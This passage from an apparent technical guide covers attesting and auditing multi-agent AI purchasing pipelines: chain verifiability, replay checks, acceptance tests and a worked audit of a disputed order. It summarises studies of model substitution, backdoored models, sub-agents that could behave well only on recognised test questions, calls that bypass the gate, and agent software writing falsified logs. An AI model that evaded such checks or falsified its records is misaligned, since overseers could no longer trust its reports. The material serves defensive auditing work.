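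Agents on separate machines can get part of the benefit by all running the same measured image, with a parameter that sets each agent's role. According to Imamura, each agent can then use its own measurement as the reference value for the others. But the image has to contain the code for every role, and the evidence must include the role parameter. Otherwise, the supplier couldn't tell the contract reader from the agent that places orders.

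For sub-agents that the buyer runs itself, the common platform is the most practical choice because one measured program does all the checking and records every start. The platform can't measure a sub-agent that runs at another company, so that company has to send evidence, which the buyer's gate can appraise or forward.

### When only the first agent gets checked

A system can check its first agent thoroughly and still miss a bad one that the request reaches later. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* simulates a federation of eight organisations with five agents each. Its monitor compares an agent's components with the approved values only where a request first enters the federation, and not when the request reaches agents in another office or organisation. When a request crosses to a partner organisation, the only entry check is whether anyone has revoked that partner.

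When an attacker secretly replaced an agent's model, the system with the check stopped every attempt. The undefended system stopped none, because the replacement model still did the agent's job. But the attack targeted the agent that received the request directly. If the attacker had replaced the model of the second agent in line, the monitor wouldn't have compared it with anything, so there is no reason to expect a better result than without the check.

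One control did continue along the chain, a set of rules that the monitor applied to every database read and write. In an attack where one organisation told another to change its own records, the rules raised the share of attempts stopped from 16% to 71%, even though the request had already passed the entry checks. Checking every call can therefore limit the damage from an unchecked sub-agent, but it can't identify what the sub-agent runs.

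The design for a real deployment would send the signature and certificate with every hop and attest the receiving agent at each one. A separate software package released with the simulation lets an organisation require a signed report of the calling agent's model, tools and prompt with each request. The caller's host produces this report, so a compromised host could falsify it.

Even when every hop is checked, the results still have to be combined. In their survey of confidential computing for agents, Forough and colleagues call this compound attestation and list it as an open problem. Existing frameworks mostly let one verifier check one TEE, and no current design natively extends the result along a chain. The supplier may have checked agent A, which checked B, which checked C. Whether the supplier can trust C then depends on what each check established and whether B had the authority to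 check C on the supplier's behalf. For instance, B may have checked C's code against an allowlist that the supplier would not accept.

Forough and colleagues found no method that efficiently verifies a chain of agents and also covers the integrity of each agent's execution, the origin and age of its results, revocation, and the scope of delegation. They judge that Omega also doesn't fully solve freshness or tracing results over long chains. Two companies that build a chain of agents together today have to write their own rules for combining the results.

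### One unverifiable agent in the middle

Zhou's Chain Verifiability Theorem applies to a chain that starts with a person $v_0$, followed by agents $v_1, \dots, v_n$ that each work on the previous one's output. Let $v_k$ be the first agent for which nobody can confirm that its declared model produced its output. Then for every $i > k$, nobody can verify that the output of $v_i$ came from a legitimate computation that began with $v_0$, even if $v_i$ itself is perfectly verifiable.

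A compromised agent $v_k$ may have run any model and signed the output. The next agent takes this output as its input, so checking that agent can show only that it processed the input correctly. Its output is no more reliable than its input, and the same applies to each agent after it.

Suppose the freight sub-agent can't be verified and reports that the cheapest carrier charges 410 euros, even though it had a quote for 350. The purchasing agent books the carrier at 410. A verifier that checks the purchasing agent finds that it used the right model and acted correctly on the information it had.

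Zhou advises putting hard-to-verify models at the ends of the delegation tree, where no other agent depends on them. This works only if the last agent's output goes straight to a person or isn't used for anything else. The freight sub-agent is at an end of the tree, since it starts no agents of its own, but the purchasing agent uses its answer in the order. The data goes from the person to the purchasing agent, on to the sub-agent and back to the purchasing agent, so the sub-agent is in the middle of the data flow.

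The break also affects only the outputs that depend on the unverifiable agent. The contract sub-agent's answer stays verifiable if that sub-agent never used the freight comparison. The order depends on both answers, so it is no longer verifiable.

Zhou suggests repairing a broken chain with a checkpoint, such as a person's review, a TEE or a second execution. Sometimes ordinary code can do the same job with less work. For example, if the carriers sign their price quotes, the gate can find the lowest one itself, and it no longer matters which model the sub-agent ran. The theorem applies where an answer can be trusted only by verifying how an agent produced it, as with a contract summary, which no simple program can check.

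### Replaying a sub-agent's work

Many sub-agents run on hardware that can't attest them. A verifier can instead rerun the declared model on a recorded input, with the same settings, and compare the result with the original answer. Zhou calls this replay verification. The verifier needs access to the same version of the model and to the true input, which a dishonest sub-agent might misreport. The sender therefore also signs a hash of the input. If the sender and the sub-agent are both compromised, they can agree on a false input.

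Passing a few replays doesn't prove that the sub-agent always runs its declared model. Suppose it would fail on a share $e$ of its tasks. The chance that it passes $n$ independent replays is $(1-e)^n$. If it passes them all, the verifier can rule out any $e$ that would have made this less likely than some small probability $a$. This gives Zhou's Bounded Divergence Theorem:

$$e \le 1 - a^{1/n}$$

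| Replays passed, with no failures | Largest undetected share at $a = 0.05$ | At $a = 0.01$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% |

With $a = 0.05$, the verifier has 95% confidence in the bound. The bounds add up along a chain of agents, so if three agents have each passed 100 replays, up to about 9% of tasks could contain an undetected divergence in at least one agent. The confidence that all three bounds hold may be as low as 85%.

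The formula requires the verifier to draw the replayed tasks independently and at random from the agent's real work. A fixed set of test questions doesn't satisfy this, because the sub-agent could recognise them and behave well only on those. It is safer for the verifier to choose which answers to replay after the sub-agent's host has signed all of them. The result covers only the period from which the verifier drew the tasks, since somebody could change the model the next day.

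Even with perfect sampling, the bound limits only how often the sub-agent diverges, not how much harm it does. For example, a hidden instruction might take effect only on very large orders. If those make up one task in 1,000, then 100 replays have less than a 10% chance of including one.

Zhou trained backdoors into three small open models and found that 10 replays were enough to detect about 99% of the substitutions. The training had also changed the models' ordinary answers, which made the substitutions easy to catch. Zhou warns that subtler methods might not change those answers in a detectable way.

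### How well models reproduce their own answers

An honest sub-agent can pass only if its model gives nearly the same answer twice. Zhou measured this for 9 models from 7 providers, using the setting that should make the output least random. The score is the share of character positions at which two answers agree:

| Model | Average agreement with itself |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
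| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

The highest score is 5.8 times the lowest. The average agreement between answers from different models was 0.114, not far below Kimi K2.5's agreement with itself. A low score doesn't necessarily mean the content changed, because one extra word near the beginning shifts every later character. Several of these providers have since released newer models, so an operator should measure the model it uses.

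The verifier has to choose a score above which an answer passes. Zhou suggests 0.98 for code and 0.10 for prose. The average score between different models is slightly above the prose threshold, although Zhou describes it as well below, so an average answer from the wrong model would pass as prose. With the best single threshold Zhou found across all tasks, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions added up to about 43%. Zhou therefore recommends combining four measures of similarity.

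A strict threshold has problems too. A threshold of 0.98 still allows 20 characters to differ in a 1,000-character answer, which is enough to change a price. An honest sub-agent that passes each replay 99% of the time also has only a 37% chance of passing 100 in a row. One failure in 100 replays raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 3.0% to about 4.7%.

Zhou advises having agents produce structured output, such as code or JSON, for decisions that affect security. Code agents reproduced their answers perfectly in the tests. But different models also tend to write similar JSON. A model's JSON outputs matched each other only 2.6 times as well as they matched other models' outputs, compared with 12.2 times for mathematics. For the purchasing agent, the gate could compare prices and dates exactly and ignore the wording around them. Replay works poorly for the contract sub-agent because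 its answers are prose, so the buyer should run it in a TEE or have a person read its summaries before they affect an order.

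## Testing the deployment and auditing a finished run

An operator who has set up measurements, an allowlist, a gate and limits on sub-agents still has to test them. An assessor can do this by breaking one thing at a time and comparing the result with the expected one.

### Eight acceptance tests

The assessor should begin with a clean run that ought to pass, because a verifier that rejected everything would also pass every test below.

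| What the assessor does | Expected result | Fault that a different result reveals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds a tool during a session | The gate refuses the tool or applies its rule for unknown ones | The gate still relies on the launch measurement |
| Changes a tool's code but not its description | The tool's measurement no longer matches | The operator hashes only the definition |
| Answers a new nonce with old evidence | The verifier rejects it, although the signature and measurements are right | The verifier doesn't compare nonces |
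| Offers a revoked version | The gate refuses it, even if a stored result says "pass" | The list is stale, or stored results outlast a revocation |
| Swaps the model | The hash of the weights no longer matches | The evidence contains only the model's name |
| Edits the policy but keeps its version number | The verifier rejects the policy's hash | The verifier checks only the number, or nothing measures the policy |
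| Starts a sub-agent with one tool more than its parent | The gate refuses to issue the permissions | The gate compares only some of the limits |
| Sends a call around the gate | The connection fails | The agent has its own network access or keys |

The assessor should submit the forbidden calls directly instead of asking the model to make them. If the assessor adds a tool and the model ignores it, the test appears to pass even though the gate received no call to refuse.

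Each test should also change only one thing. Suppose the assessor replays yesterday's evidence, which includes a tool version that the verifier has since revoked. The verifier rejects the evidence because of the version, so the assessor doesn't learn whether it checks the nonce. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) recommends specifying the exact input for each test, the check that should reject it, and the decision the relying party should then make.

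The nonce check needs its own test because a verifier can omit it. When Sokolov ran evidence from a software TPM through the open-source verifier Veraison, its unmodified reference scheme for TPMs checked the signature and the registers but never compared the nonce, so it could have accepted a replayed quote. If an operator can't add the comparison to the verifier, the relying party has to compare the nonce itself and reject any evidence that doesn't match.

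If a hosted tool produces no evidence, the changed-code test will fail. The assessor can confirm this with a test server that the operator controls. The best the gate can do in this case is record "identity only" for the call and limit the data it sends.

To test the forbidden route, the assessor should try a direct network connection, a shell command and any permitted tool that could forward a request. In *Hearsay*, a study of the records that agent programs keep, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) confined each agent to a network whose only exit was a logging proxy. No outside connection succeeded in any of 84 runs.

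### Live tests, unit tests and after-the-fact tracing

The summary of Zhou's certificate system reports tests on pipelines of 5 to 20 agents, 7 end-to-end attacks, no false positives and less than 0.02% overhead. These results come from different experiments:

| Kind of test | What it covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live, 5 agents, real calls to Claude models | 90 clean runs | No false alarms, and about 10 milliseconds of checks in a run of 60 seconds |
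| Live, same pipeline | 7 attacks | All detected, one of them only after the run |
| Simulated tool delays | 5, 10 and 20 agents | 6.9, 12.9 and 30 milliseconds of checks per run |
| Unit tests | 9 attacks on certificates, credentials and records | The software handled each one correctly |
| Tracing in recorded attacks on an Nvidia research assistant | 2 kinds of prompt injection | The records could show where the hostile text entered, but stopped nothing |

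The overhead of below 0.02% therefore applies to 5 agents. For 20 agents, there is no live running time to compare with the 30 milliseconds. No false alarms occurred in 90 runs, but the true rate could be as high as 3.3% per run, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a buyer with 100 tasks a day would have about three wrongly refused each day.

Certificate and record checks caught all six live attacks. In three of them, an agent gained an unlisted tool, used a different Claude model from the one in its certificate, or ran a tool with altered code. The other three involved starting a sub-agent without a valid certificate, exceeding the allowed delegation depth, and changing a stored record.

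In the seventh attack, the analysis agent had a correct certificate and model name but returned text that the attacker had written. Only a replay after the pipeline had finished revealed this, although the paper's summary describes all seven detections as real-time. If the attacker had targeted the purchasing agent, its order would have gone out before the replay.

None of the seven attacks replayed old evidence, used a revoked version, edited a policy or went around the gate, so an operator who adopts the system has to test those four cases separately. Like the tampering tests in Proof-of-Guardrail, the attacks show that particular checks work, but they do not show that the checks are impossible to avoid.

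### What each record must hold

Once a run is over, an auditor depends on what the gate and other parties wrote down. A record of one call by the purchasing agent's freight sub-agent could contain:

| Field | Example | What the auditor can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Number 19, and the hash of record 18 | Whether anyone removed or reordered records |
| Component and measurement | Freight-quote tool 2.3.2, with its hash | Whether the version was on the allowlist that day |
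| Verifier's result and time | Pass, issued at 9:25 | Whether the result was still current |
| Policy | Version 12, with its hash | Which rules the gate applied |
| Caller and its permissions | Freight sub-agent, with a hash of its permissions | Whether it was entitled to make the call |
| Time, input and output | 9:41, with a hash of the request and of the answer | Whether the content that somebody produces later is the original |

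Zhou's records contain similar fields, carry signatures from both sides of each exchange, and take up about 250 bytes each. At that size, the records of the purchasing agent's 30 calls and 2 sub-agent starts would take up about 8 kilobytes. Somebody also has to keep the original requests and answers, because an auditor can check them against their hashes but can't recover them that way. The gate should mix a random value into each hash so that nobody can uncover a request or answer by hashing guesses.

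Each side of a call should write its own record. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that users, agents and services all do this, with a common identifier to link their records. A service records the request it received, which may differ from the one the agent reported. If a record has no attestation evidence, its writer can note that.

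### Binding an action record to the machine that wrote it

A signature on a record identifies the key that signed it, but not the software that was using the key. Sokolov proposes to connect the two with an action evidence package, a signed record of one action, the authority for it and its outcome. In the draft's example, a person authorises an agent to pay one supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. When the agent pays, the procedure is:

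1. A recorder hashes the authorisation, the exact payment instruction and the payment service's reply, and puts these hashes in a record. The record also refers to recent evidence about the machine.
2. The machine extends a TPM register with the record's hash $h$, which changes the register's value from $R_0$ to $H(R_0 \,\|\, h)$.
3. The TPM signs the registers together with a digest of $h$ and the verifier's nonce.
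4. The verifier starts from the approved value $R_0$, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the signed registers. It also checks the nonce.
5. The relying party checks separately that the authorisation covers the payment and that nobody has used the same record before.

Every record produces a different register value, so an allowlist can't list the values in advance. The verifier needs a reference value only for the state before the record. If somebody later changes the payment service's reply, the hash no longer matches and the relying party rejects the record.

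The latest version of the proposal, version 06, dated 31 August 2026, is an individual Internet-Draft that no IETF working group has adopted. It expires on 4 March 2027. In the proposal's test, Veraison accepted the correct state and rejected both a changed outcome and a forged quote, but the test covered only the evidence about the machine. The companion paper, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes a smaller test with a purpose-built verifier that did compare the nonce and rejected a replay. Both tests used a software TPM, so they demonstrate the method without the protection of real hardware.

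Sokolov states several limits. The binding doesn't prove that the agent's own report is true. If the recorder writes that a payment succeeded when it failed, the TPM signs the hash of a false record. The evidence identifies the recorder or the model only if the machine measures them. A hash chain by itself doesn't stop somebody from deleting the latest records or showing different versions of the log to different people.

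### Omega's tamper-evident log

Omega, the cloud platform of Bodea and colleagues, keeps an append-only log for each application. It writes the entries in protected memory, which the agents can't access. The log records each agent's start and end, its tasks, its calls to models, tools and other agents, each policy decision and the results. The user receives the relevant part of the log with the answer.

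The log eventually goes to a disk that the cloud operator controls. The operator can't read the encrypted entries or alter them unnoticed, but could replace the whole log with yesterday's copy, in which every hash and signature is still valid. To detect this, Omega's storage layer numbers the entries with a trusted counter that only goes up, so the last entry in an old copy has a lower number than the counter.

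Omega's signed report covers the input, the policies and the result, but Bodea and colleagues don't list a hash of the log among its contents. The user can trust the log because it arrives over an encrypted connection to the attested platform. A supplier who received the log from the buyer wouldn't have that assurance, so the report would need to include the log's hash for the supplier to check that the log hadn't been changed.

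### An audit of one disputed order

Suppose the purchasing agent places an order for 4,200 euros at 10:00, including 410 for freight. The buyer later refuses to pay, saying that a carrier was offering to ship the order for 350 that morning and that somebody must have tampered with the agent.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, advises an auditor to define the claim before reading any records. The claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions it covers, the records that will be used to judge it, who wrote them, and the rule for deciding whether it holds. In this case, the claim is that every call that led to the order complied with policy version 12. That policy accepts only listed versions and requires a verifier's result at most 10 minutes old for any tool that can attest itself. The records come from the buyer's gate, the freight tool's publisher and the supplier's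 server.

The auditor then works backwards from the order:

1. The hash of the order that reached the supplier matches the request in the gate's last record, number 32.
2. All signatures are valid, and each record contains the hash of the one before. The supplier received the hash of record 31 with the order and kept it, so the buyer can't have rewritten the earlier records since.
3. The order used answers from both sub-agents. Their start records show approved models and narrower permissions than the parent's.
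4. The buyer produces the original requests and answers, and they match their hashes.
5. The auditor compares each tool's version with that morning's allowlist, and the time of each call with the time of the verifier's result.

| Tool | Calls | Where it ran | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catalogue search | 8 | Buyer's measured machine | Listed version, current result |
| Messages to suppliers | 4 | Buyer's measured machine | Listed version, current result |
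| Contract reader | 6, by the contract sub-agent | Buyer's measured machine | Listed version, current result |
| Currency converter | 4 | Hosted service without evidence | Operator's identity only |
| Freight quote | 7, by the freight sub-agent | Publisher's TEE | Listed version, but one expired result |
| Order placement | 1 | Supplier's server | Matches the supplier's own record |

The expired result belongs to record 19. At 9:41, the freight sub-agent requested the 410-euro quote. The gate relied on a result from 9:25 that had expired at 9:35, when it should have requested new evidence first. In the terms of *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, the call was "authorised" but its evidence was "expired". That is less serious than "contested", which means the measurements don't match.

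One proven exception contradicts the claim. The gate's own hash was correct, so the fault must be in its reviewed code, its settings or its clock, and other runs may have the same problem. The auditor can also conclude that the order was within the 5,000-euro limit and that the supplier received it unaltered. The seven freight answers show that 410 was the lowest price the sub-agent received, so it didn't overlook a cheaper one.

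The auditor can't conclude that anyone tampered with the freight tool. If the tool updates about once every 30 days, the chance of an ordinary update in those 16 minutes is about 0.04%, though an attacker could have picked that moment. Evidence from later in the same connection would help rule out new code.

The records also don't show whether a carrier was really offering 350 euros. They cover what the tool returned, so the auditor would have to ask the carrier. A person would have to read the contract to judge whether the contract sub-agent summarised it correctly. The audit doesn't settle who has to pay the difference, which is a legal question.

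### How an auditor notices a missing record

The audit found 32 records, but the agent may have made another call that nobody recorded. The records are numbered consecutively, so if somebody had deleted record 19, the gap between 18 and 20 would be obvious. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for investigating agents after an incident, uses this kind of numbering at five points: calls to models, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation. The operator also signs a list beforehand of what the system will record, so an investigator can tell evidence that has gone missing from evidence that nobody planned to collect.

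Deleting the last few records leaves no gap in the numbering, so another party has to hold the latest number or hash, as the supplier did. A call that bypassed the gate also leaves no gap, because it never got a number.

Zhao proves that a better signature can't solve this. If an agent follows the policy except for one forbidden call that it doesn't record, its log is identical, including every signature and hash, to the one it would have produced without that call. Nobody who reads only that log can tell whether the call happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system that anchors agents' logs on a blockchain, explicitly leaves completeness out of its goals.

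The auditor therefore needs a record from somebody else, and has to check each record against the other. If the freight tool's publisher logged eight requests and the gate logged only seven, a call may have bypassed the gate, the gate may have lost a record, or somebody else may have used the buyer's account. In a similar example from Zhao, a mail server lists four emails but the agent's signed log lists only three. Since a person might have sent the fourth from the same account, the right verdict on that email is "undecidable".

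Records also disappear without any attack. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a shared log silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% with eight. At the lower rate, the purchasing agent would lose about 3 of its 32 records. A single process should do all the writing and number each record before saving it. As Zhou points out, if even one record is lost, the auditor can no longer trace anything that depended on that call back to the person who started the task.

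### Why an intact record can still be false

Dai and colleagues modified a coding agent's software to write false records while it ran. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The software's own hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, because a hash chain detects only changes made after a record is written.

Unmodified software can produce misleading records too. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in them indicated a gap.

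Careful reading doesn't reliably detect altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, one AI model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, detected 37% of the alterations.

A separate log of the traffic between the software and the model worked much better. Comparing it with the agents' records revealed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms among 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

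Two matching logs can both be wrong if the false information arrived before either was written. In another experiment, the software changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the log of model traffic also showed a pass. A separate log of the programs that had run recorded the test's real exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred. For the disputed order, the carrier's own price records would provide the same check, since the gate and the freight tool would both correctly record 410 euros even if the tool had made up the figure.
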